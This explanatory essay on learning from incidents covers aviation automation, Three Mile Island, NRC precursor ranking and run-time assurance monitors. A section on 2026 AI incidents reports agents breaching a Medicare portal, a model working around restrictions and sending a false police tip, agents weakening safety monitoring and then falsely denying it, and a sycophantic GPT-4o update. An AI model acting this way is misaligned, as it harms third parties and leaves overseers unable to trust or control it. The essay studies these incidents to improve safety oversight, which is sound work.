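The stall warning also gave misleading feedback. The computers ignored the angle-of-attack vanes whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, and raising it again silenced the warning. This made the wrong action seem right, much as the typhoid doctor's tests kept seeming to confirm his judgment.

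The two crews differed more in how much time and feedback they had than in flying experience. Haynes had nearly 30,000 flight hours, but the Air France crew was experienced too, with about 11,000 hours for the captain and more than 6,500 for the copilot in the left-hand seat. Haynes's crew knew at once that its controls were dead and had 44 minutes to learn a new way of flying. The Air France crew had about a minute before the stall, and some of its instruments were wrong.

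Two flights chosen for their contrast cannot show how often experience saves an aircraft. The crew of the Japanese 747 was also experienced, and flew for about half an hour without hydraulics before crashing. Ordinary pilots could also handle the fault that the Air France crew faced. The BEA studied 13 earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way, and all of those crews kept control.

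### What surprise does to a practised skill

An experiment by Casner and colleagues suggested that surprise alone can spoil a pilot's trained response to an emergency. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that the pilots also took longer to react when the emergencies were unexpected.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. All had just practised recovering from stalls. For one test, the researchers told them when the stall would come. For the other, they told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and a session on sensory illusions had begun. They then asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, and triggered the stall while the pilot was looking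 at it.

| What the pilot should do | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to stop the stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because pilots had to look back at the instruments. No pilot did better in the surprise test, and 14 of the 20 did worse, but all of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Several had also failed steps in the stall they expected, so longer training might have made the skill hold up better.

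Experience may not protect pilots much in a sudden emergency. In a master's thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, Kinney (2018) compared students, private pilots and commercial pilots in a simulator. Unexpected engine failures and stalls worsened their performance, and the three levels of expertise did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein. Thousands of uneventful hours teach a pilot little about the first seconds of an emergency. According to a study for EASA, people can drop a well-learned procedure in those seconds and do whatever first comes to mind.

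After the stall experiment, the same Dutch researchers tested a remedy. They had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures for half an hour in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that most of them did not know well. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times before moving to the next. The other ten were not told what would fail, and they met the failures in mixed order, with varied timing and wind. During practice, this second group took longer to work out what had failed.

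In the final test, one engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. None of the pilots had practised landing with both failures. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with repetitive practice did. Four of the other eight lost control in the air. When they began to lose control at low speed, three pilots in the repetitive group added power, which made the imbalance worse.

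Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding of uneven thrust but not their general ability to handle surprises. In a separate test with a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the two groups did about equally well. The study was small, and it tested the pilots soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

Other researchers have tried to train the reaction itself. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which crews who had learned to manage the moments after a shock did well in two simulator scenarios. Gillen advised concentrating on the first 30 seconds.

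Realistic practice can also teach a bad habit. To practice a full stall, a pilot may have to continue past the stall warnings, which outside training require an immediate response.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Pilots and operators get less everyday practice as machines take over the routine work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, in a short paper called *Ironies of Automation*, that this undermines the reason for keeping a person there at all. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they cannot foresee everything, so they leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought that this arrangement asked for several things people cannot do:

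- **Watching.** People cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.
- **Checking.** If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the person cannot tell in time whether each one is right.
- **Taking over by hand.** Physical skill fades without use, and the moment of takeover is usually when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual.
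- **Working out what is wrong.** People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only watched has less to draw on, and needs time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing.

The loss of skill is hard to see in the first generation of supervisors, because they learned the job by hand. Bainbridge worried about later generations. She argued that the automation that fails least often needs the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

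A NASA experiment published in 2014 tested part of this argument on 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Only two said that, in their regular flying, they at least sometimes used neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls. Their manual flying skills had still declined little. They occasionally strayed from their assigned height or speed, but mostly flew accurately.

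The pilots' mental skills had declined more. When they had to navigate without the flight computer and its map, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a mistake.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such faults. One failure made all the airspeed readings false, as on Flight 447. Every pilot noticed something was wrong, and 15 of the 16 eventually worked out what it was. But 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

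About every two minutes during normal flying, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the flight computer did the navigation, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without it. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most made the most navigation errors and also tended to set off the stall warning most often.

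This supports Bainbridge's claims about mental skills much more strongly than her claims about physical ones. It does not prove that automation caused the decline, because nobody had measured the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. The researchers had also told the copilot not to point out mistakes, although a real copilot would have done so. The link with wandering thoughts suggests that pilots can keep some of the skill by following what the computer is doing, but the researchers questioned how far people can be made to pay attention to a machine that rarely fails.

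### Supervising advanced reactors

Reactor designers now propose to go further than aviation has, leaving operators little to do by hand. Some also want a single control centre to oversee several reactors at different sites. Morrow and Hughes Green list hazards that Bainbridge would have recognised. Long quiet periods end in a sudden rush of mental work, which they say already happens in today's plants and expect to be more pronounced in the new ones. Operators may trust the automation too much, or trust it too little and step in when they should not. They may also forget which mode the system is in, or act on the wrong reactor.

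In their account, supervision is hardest when the system acts largely on its own but the operator is still expected to step in when something unforeseen happens. The operator then has to understand what the system is doing and know where its limits are. More automation does not necessarily make supervision harder, because the job is simple if the operator can do nothing except shut the reactor down.

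Remote operation adds to this problem. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, cites research on remote air traffic control and shipping, where people responsible for several places at once had serious trouble with the workload. At a reactor with both a remote centre and a local control room, staff would also have to hand over control between the two. Even small differences between their screens, such as the meaning of a colour, could mislead the crew taking over about the state of the plant.

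Bainbridge's central point is now close to professional consensus. HFES, the American society of human-factors specialists, expects in its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) that even fully automated plants will need people to diagnose problems during operation and to manage shutdowns that the designers did not foresee. Some developers would dispute this, since they aim for designs that need no human rescue, and nobody has the operating record to settle it. The Swedish regulator, SSM, notes in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable data yet support the assumption that safer designs and more automation allow for fewer operators. American regulators are still preparing to write guidance on autonomous reactors, and NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include a May report on what they would need to know to do so.

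### Has automation made flying safer?

The obvious objection to Bainbridge is that airliners have become both far more automated and far safer since 1983. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* gives 40 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 and 0.14 in a recent five-year period, a nearly 300-fold drop. Airbus's yearly statistics allow a more direct comparison because they group airliners by generation. The newest generation, whose computers stop pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft, has a clearly lower fatal accident rate than the one before it.

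The figures do not isolate the effect of automation. Engines, weather forecasts, navigation and maintenance also improved, and the source of the 1959 comparison credits pilot training. Airbus sells the aircraft it compares, and newer aircraft may fly more often for airlines with more money. Still, such a large fall would be hard to explain if automation had done more harm than good.

Automation can make crews worse at handling emergencies, as Bainbridge argued, and still save lives. Suppose that crews flying by hand face 1,000 difficult situations and mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing ten accidents. Automation then handles 990 of these situations without an accident. The crews, now out of practice, face only the ten most unusual cases and mishandle three, each causing an accident. Their failure rate has risen from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, but the number of accidents has fallen from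 ten to three.

The remaining accidents will also tend to begin differently, with the automation disconnecting and the crew failing to work out what is happening, as on Flight 447. Landman and colleagues cite Boeing figures from 2016 in which loss of control in flight was the largest category of fatal accidents. Going back to manual flying would cause more accidents than it prevented. It makes more sense for pilots to regularly practice the mental work that automation has taken over, as the NASA researchers recommended.

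Kahneman and Klein find that algorithms clearly outperform people in two opposite settings. In one, the cues are so weak that only statistical methods can use them consistently. In the other, events are so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention, as with driverless airport trains. An emergency that no designer foresaw fits neither setting. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising algorithms in case conditions change, but they concede that people become passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge.

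### What has a counterpart in AI training

Developers who train a controller in simulation often give it something close to an operator's varied practice. They change the friction, sensor delays or object weights at random on every run, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the controller cannot rely on one version of the world. Simulation can also expose it to a rare fault millions of times, which removes much of the problem of rarity, provided that somebody knew about the fault and put it in the simulator.

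Developers can also add the recording of a real incident to the training data, retrain the model and install the result in every copy at once, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. But retraining can damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A trained model that nobody alters does not lose skill through disuse, so Bainbridge's argument applies to the people who back it up, not to the model.

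Reinforcement learning can produce the near-miss bias too. If the reward depends only on whether the run ended well, a lucky escape gets the same reward as a safe run, and training strengthens whatever the controller did. Engineers can correct this by also penalising lost safety margin, such as when coolant pressure comes close to its limit, but they have to think of each margin in advance.

Learning on the spot is harder for AI to match. A person can change after one event, without anyone deciding it should happen. Fitch got better at controlling the plane with its throttles as he did it. Most AI models stop learning when training ends. A language model can use what it has seen earlier in the same task, but afterward it keeps nothing unless the surrounding software saves notes for it.

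Debriefing has only a partial counterpart for language models. An engineer can ask a model why it recommended something, but the answer may not describe what produced the recommendation. People have a similar weakness, as the nurses showed. The researchers who studied them worked around this by going through specific cases and then confirming the signs with nurses at another hospital. Engineers could test a model's explanation in a similar way, by changing the reading it cites and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

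## How industries learn from incidents

In September 1977, the crew of a reactor in Ohio faced a fault that their training had not covered, and took about 25 minutes to diagnose it. Eighteen months later, a crew in Pennsylvania faced the same fault at a reactor from the same supplier. Nobody had told them what happened in Ohio, and about half of their reactor's fuel melted.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

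A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under such high pressure that it stays liquid at about 300°C. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of water with steam above it, controls that pressure. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out. If the valve then sticks open, the reactor loses cooling water.

During such a leak, the water level in the pressuriser is misleading because it rises even though the reactor is running short of water. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the reactor starts to boil, and the bubbles push water up into the tank.

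On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant, then about six months old, was running at 9 per cent power when a false signal cut the water supply to one of its steam generators. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand. Within six minutes the cooling water had reached boiling point, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later the operator realised the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line.

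Nobody was hurt and the fuel survived. Afterwards the plant monitored the system that had sent the false signal, planned extra alarms and installed a relay that had been missing from the relief valve's circuit. These changes dealt with equipment and did not correct the belief that a full pressuriser meant a full reactor.

### Three warnings

President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the later accident in Pennsylvania. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the Davis-Besse operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water, apparently because they saw the level rising.

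Three people had recognised the danger more than a year before the accident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed how the water level could rise while pressure fell, and his work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

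The supplier and the NRC had each investigated the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, but neither told the other plants what their operators should do. NRC analysts later estimated that the event had about a 7 per cent chance of ending in core damage.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stuck there. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

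The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators saw the pressuriser filling up and worried that it would lose its cushion of steam, which would make the pressure hard to control. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours and the core boiled partly dry. According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

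The control room made the diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident the previous April, but the company had changed nothing.

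The accident released little radioactivity. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. But the accident destroyed the reactor, and the commission expected it to cost at least a billion dollars.

The commission found that the operators' decisions had turned a minor incident into a serious one. But it also found that their training was deficient and that the plant's procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the essential fact that the reactor would keep losing water until somebody closed the second valve. Derivan, who had been shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

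### What the industry built afterwards

The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the industry's trade association, NEI. Pâte (1986), then INPO's chief executive, listed its first four programmes as inspecting plants, accrediting their training, sharing operating experience and helping plants that needed it.

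In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the companies help each other to this extent. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong interest in how well the others ran theirs.

The NRC also required better control-room instruments and put at least two resident inspectors at each plant. In April 1981 it issued a guide with new requirements for training simulators. A year after the accident, an INPO spokesman told Time that the industry had been training people "to run plants as if they always ran correctly", and that trainees now had to deal with unexpected situations.

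### Detecting and reporting

American nuclear plants must phone the NRC about the most urgent events within one to eight hours, and must send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days for a wider range of events. Plants must report every event that meets the listed criteria, whether or not they think it offers a lesson. The list includes many events that harm nobody, such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of a safety function.

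INPO's staff read all of these reports. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains that a report often leaves out what makes an event important, so each company named someone the staff could phone with questions. Plants could also post a notice on a shared computer network soon after an event, partly to stop rumours.

Airlines also use flight-data monitoring, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Software checks the recordings of every flight and flags those that broke certain limits, for example by descending too steeply close to the runway. One steep descent may be a pilot's mistake, but if dozens of crews descend too steeply at the same airport, the approach procedure is probably at fault, which no single pilot would have known.

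The recordings show what the aircraft did but rarely why. For that, airlines need pilots to talk.

### Protecting the reporter

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood how low they could fly after the controller cleared them for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

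The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports, in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power over pilots, and its analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter before they pass a report on. The FAA will generally not penalise a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

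NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They reveal problems and how people get into them, but are a poor measure of how common those problems are. A rise in reports about one runway may mean the runway has become more dangerous, or that someone at the local airline has been encouraging pilots to file reports.

### Who investigates

Countries with large aviation industries give accident investigation to a body that neither writes the rules nor enforces them. An investigator who worked for the regulator would sometimes have to find that a colleague had approved a bad design. In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents. It cannot order an airline or the FAA to make changes, but it can criticise the FAA in public, as it did over the 737 MAX.

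American nuclear power has no equivalent of the NTSB. The NRC investigates events at plants it licensed itself, but it has tried to get some of the NTSB's independence by separating the two jobs internally. When it moved its event analysts to the research office in 1998, the commissioners insisted that the analysts stay independent of licensing, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). They are still less independent than a separate agency would be, because they answer to the same commissioners as the licensing staff.

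### Ranking events by risk

An industry that collects thousands of reports has to find the few that matter. The NRC does this with its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A review committee recommended such analysis in 1978, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer after Three Mile Island.

The analysts estimate how close an event came to damaging the core. For an event that disturbs the plant, such as losing power from the grid, they calculate the chance of core damage given that the event occurred, called the conditional core damage probability. They count anything that failed during the event as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing, whether it worked or was never called on.

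Suppose a plant loses grid power. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 20. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core for a while, but it fails one time in 10. There is also a one-in-ten chance that grid power does not return in time. The core is damaged only if everything fails:

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 40,000

Now suppose that one diesel did break down during the event, while the other ran perfectly and the grid came back after ten minutes. The first fraction becomes 1, and the others stay as they were:

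1 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 2,000

The good outcome does not affect the result, and this corrects for the bias that led people in the near-miss experiments to rate a lucky manager highly. The analysts also have to ask why the diesel broke down. If the cause was contaminated fuel from a shared tank, the second diesel might have had a 50% chance of failing too, which would raise the result to 1 in 200.

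A fault can also lie hidden without disturbing anything. The analysts then multiply the increase in risk by the time it lasted. A diesel at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed a test in October 2024, and the NRC counted 94 days during which it could not have done its job. If losing one diesel raised a plant's core damage frequency from 1 to 3 in 100,000 per year, 94 days would add

(2 × 10⁻⁵) × 94/365 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

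The NRC counts a hidden fault as a precursor if it adds 10⁻⁶ or more to the chance of core damage. The threshold is sometimes higher for events that disturb the plant, so that ordinary shutdowns do not fill the list. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford caught fire and the reactor shut down. The fire also damaged a second transformer, so half of the safety equipment had to run on its diesel generator. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 170,000. Waterford's threshold for such events was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

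In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas plant failed to open from its control-room switch. In *Final ASP Analysis*, Hunter (2025) estimated the added risk at 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the fault could have lasted about a year.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows how few reported events turn out to be precursors. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. A first screening removed 141, and closer analysis left nine precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth, involving a diesel generator at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no event report. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them, both of which began with a loss of grid power, carried about 65 per cent of the total risk. A simple count would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

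### Passing the lesson on

INPO expected only 3 or 4 per cent of plant events to deserve a full analysis. Its reviewers sorted reports into significant, possibly significant and not significant. A second reviewer independently checked every report that the first had dismissed, because a wrongly dismissed report would get no further attention, as had happened with Davis-Besse.

When an analysis led to recommendations, INPO told plants what they needed to achieve and left each company to decide how. That makes sense for plants with different equipment, but a company could wrongly decide that a warning did not apply to it. INPO therefore had companies report what they had done, and then assessed whether the whole process was working.

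Such checks can find gaps years after an accident. After Three Mile Island, plants had to have an engineer available to advise the shift supervisor in an emergency. When Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater in June 1985, the adviser was on call instead of in the control room. He was not needed, but the NRC surveyed the industry about a year later and found three plants without an adviser on shift.

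Aviation failed at this stage in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB reviewed existing data and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter there had come within about one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft had come within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this data but kept the helicopter route open.

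### Does it work?

The best evidence comes from industries with enough failures to analyse statistically. In a 2010 study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai estimated how the chance of a failed launch depended on earlier successes and failures. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and the knowledge they gained from failures also faded more slowly.

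Rocket builders may have improved for other reasons. New rockets fail more often, and engineers would have fixed many early problems anyway. An organisation that kept failing might also have lost its funding and dropped out of the data. Still, these explanations don't easily account for why knowledge from failure lasted longer than knowledge from success.

In a 2002 study of American airlines, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents. One explanation is that people respond to a run of similar events with a single quick fix, but look for deeper problems when the events vary.

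Near misses are a harder test, since the main purpose of a reporting system is to learn before anyone dies. Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. Davis-Besse was a near miss of this last kind, which is a good reason to calculate the risk of an event instead of relying on how alarming it felt.

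The trend in nuclear power is encouraging but hard to interpret. The NRC counted 138 precursors in an earlier ten-year review and 74 in the decade to 2024, while the number of reactors fell by only about a tenth. The NRC also sees no significant upward trend and takes this as a sign that its oversight works, but the evidence is weak because a modest increase could easily go undetected with so few events. Precursors involving diesel generators have become more common, with 16 in three years, equal to the highest number on record.

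### Reports nobody makes, and warnings that become normal

An industry cannot learn from an incident that nobody recognises. The NRC must report its most serious class of event, "abnormal occurrences", to Congress. One incident involving nuclear material was left out of the report for the year it happened because nobody notified the agency at the time, and the contractor who screens the database did not recognise its importance until January 2026.

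Hindsight also distorts the record. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended think the ending was more predictable than others do. The three warnings before Three Mile Island arrived among thousands of reports about other things, though they look unmistakable now. If investigators conclude only that somebody should have noticed the warnings, they will not help the next person who has to find one among so many reports.

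Engineers can also see a warning, report it properly and still get used to it. NASA's original rules for the space shuttle did not allow its fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter. Foam came off the tank on the first flight in 1981, and the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* found that it had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Each safe return gave managers another reason to treat the damage as a maintenance job. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her study of the earlier *Challenger* accident.

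In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of a space shuttle's booster rockets. Managers asked for a study and kept flying. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off, a piece of foam the size of a briefcase hit its left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The engineers estimated the damage with software that had been tested only on far smaller pieces. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

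NASA had once been unusually strict about failures. George Low, who had managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, said in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980) that "no failure was too small to report" and that engineers had to understand and correct every one. He offered this as a lesson for the nuclear industry. Two decades later, shuttle engineers still reported failures, but managers no longer required an explanation before the next flight.

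The nuclear industry had a similar case at Davis-Besse, where staff had been cleaning up boric acid deposits for years. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC rated the plant's condition as a significant precursor, meaning it carried at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage.

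### AI incidents in 2026

AI developers have begun to publish reports of their own incidents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May and June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

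Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website, and about two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

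These cases resemble precursors because they did little harm and showed a model overstepping its limits, although none of the systems was controlling a plant or an aircraft. Developers also have an advantage over plant operators in detecting incidents, because they can log everything an agent does and so have a fuller record than most flight recorders provide. But the delays show that a complete log is not much use until a person or monitoring program looks for the right thing in it.

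The later stages are much less developed. OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated their own incidents and chose what to publish. Neither count is a rate, since 19 cases could come from a thousand agent runs or a billion. There is no common scale for ranking incidents across companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the forum does not inspect them as INPO inspects power plants.

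The Medicare breach came a month before the false police tip. Nobody can say whether a prompt warning from OpenAI would have led Anthropic to restrict its own agents in time to prevent the tip. But the affected government itself waited about three months, whereas an American reactor owner must phone the NRC about an urgent event the same day.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims, with extra reviews after serious incidents. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change, so a yearly inspection would not be enough.

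### What AI developers must report

The law now requires some reports, mostly after harm has occurred.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | Listed events, many of them harmless | 1 to 8 hours by phone, 60 days in writing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
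| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The EU's high-risk rules cover safety components in electricity supply. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AI in aircraft mostly comes under aviation law instead.

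California's last trigger is the closest in these laws to a precursor, because nobody has to be hurt. It applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. It is debatable whether that would qualify, and the Medicare breach probably would not.

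California also protects employees who report serious dangers at their company. That is useful, but it is closer to a whistleblowing law than to NASA's scheme, which lets people report their own ordinary mistakes.

The gap is even wider for control rooms. Suppose an AI assistant recommends a dangerous valve setting, and the operator notices and ignores it. Nobody is harmed, and none of the rules in the table would require a report, even though the same model might be giving the same advice at 50 other plants.

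### One fix for every copy

If that operator did report the bad advice, the developer could correct the model or add a check on its output, and update all 50 plants within hours, whereas INPO had to persuade each company separately.

A shared update can spread a bad fix as fast as a good one. Suppose each correction has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious new fault. If 94 reactors each devise their own correction, and their mistakes are independent, about one reactor will probably end up with a fault, and almost never more than a handful. If all 94 install the same updated model, there is a 1 per cent chance that every reactor has the fault; otherwise none does. The average number of faulty reactors is the same in both cases, but the shared update makes a common-cause failure across the whole fleet possible.

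OpenAI had a mild incident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and early users had liked the new version, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A developer can withdraw an update as quickly as it installs one, but this prevents harm only if someone notices the problem in time.

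A fix can also be too narrow. Davis-Besse replaced a relay but did not correct its operators' misunderstanding. Similarly, if a model submits false tips to police websites because it works around obstacles when it should stop, training it only to never submit such tips leaves the underlying problem uncorrected. Engineers can check for this by testing the corrected model in new situations that could trigger the same problem, as well as replaying the original incident.

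The usual precaution is to install an update at a few sites first. If ten reactors ran the corrected model for three months without trouble, they would accumulate about 22,000 hours. By the 3/r rule, that is enough to rule out a new fault that appears more often than about once in 7,300 hours, but not a rarer one. During the trial, the other 84 reactors would be running the version with the known defect. The developer has to weigh the risk of leaving that defect in place against the risk that the update may have introduced a new one.

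## Safety that does not depend on the controller

Choosing between a known defect and a possible new one is much easier if neither can cause an accident. Engineers can sometimes arrange this by having a separate, simpler system that can overrule a controller they cannot fully verify. They call this run-time assurance, because some of the safety checks happen while the system is running.

### A trusted backup

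In the 1990s Lui Sha and other computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex to let engineers try upgraded control software on a working machine without endangering it. The old controller stayed in place and took over if the new one went wrong. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example because its flight computers have a sophisticated normal control program and a simpler backup based on the older 747.

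The standards body ASTM International published a version for drones in 2017, called F3269, and widened it in 2021 to cover other aircraft. Its main parts are:

- **The complex function.** This is the controller that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network.
- **The monitor.** It checks many times a second whether the aircraft is still inside a safe region, which engineers define in advance by limits on things like height and speed.
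- **The switch.** It takes control away from the complex function when the aircraft reaches the edge of that region.
- **The recovery function.** This is the trusted backup, which may do no more than level the wings and climb.

Engineers have to build the last three as rigorously as the hazard requires, but can hold the complex function to a lower standard. The monitor does not have to judge whether the controller's decisions are good. Checking that a drone is high enough is much easier than checking that a neural network will always choose a sensible route.

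A state belongs in the safe region only if the backup, starting from that state, can still prevent an accident. This excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car five metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres an hour is undamaged, but no brakes can stop it in time.

### How early the switch must act

Suppose a learned controller flies a survey drone that must never go below 30 metres. The drone is descending at 10 metres per second. It takes half a second for the monitor to notice a problem, the switch to act and the backup to take effect. Engineers have to assume that the controller does the worst it can during that half second, which here means accelerating downwards at 4 metres per second squared. The backup can then slow the descent at the same rate.

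- Height lost during the delay: 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 5.5 metres, by which time the drone is descending at 12 metres per second
- Height lost while the backup stops the descent: 12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18 metres
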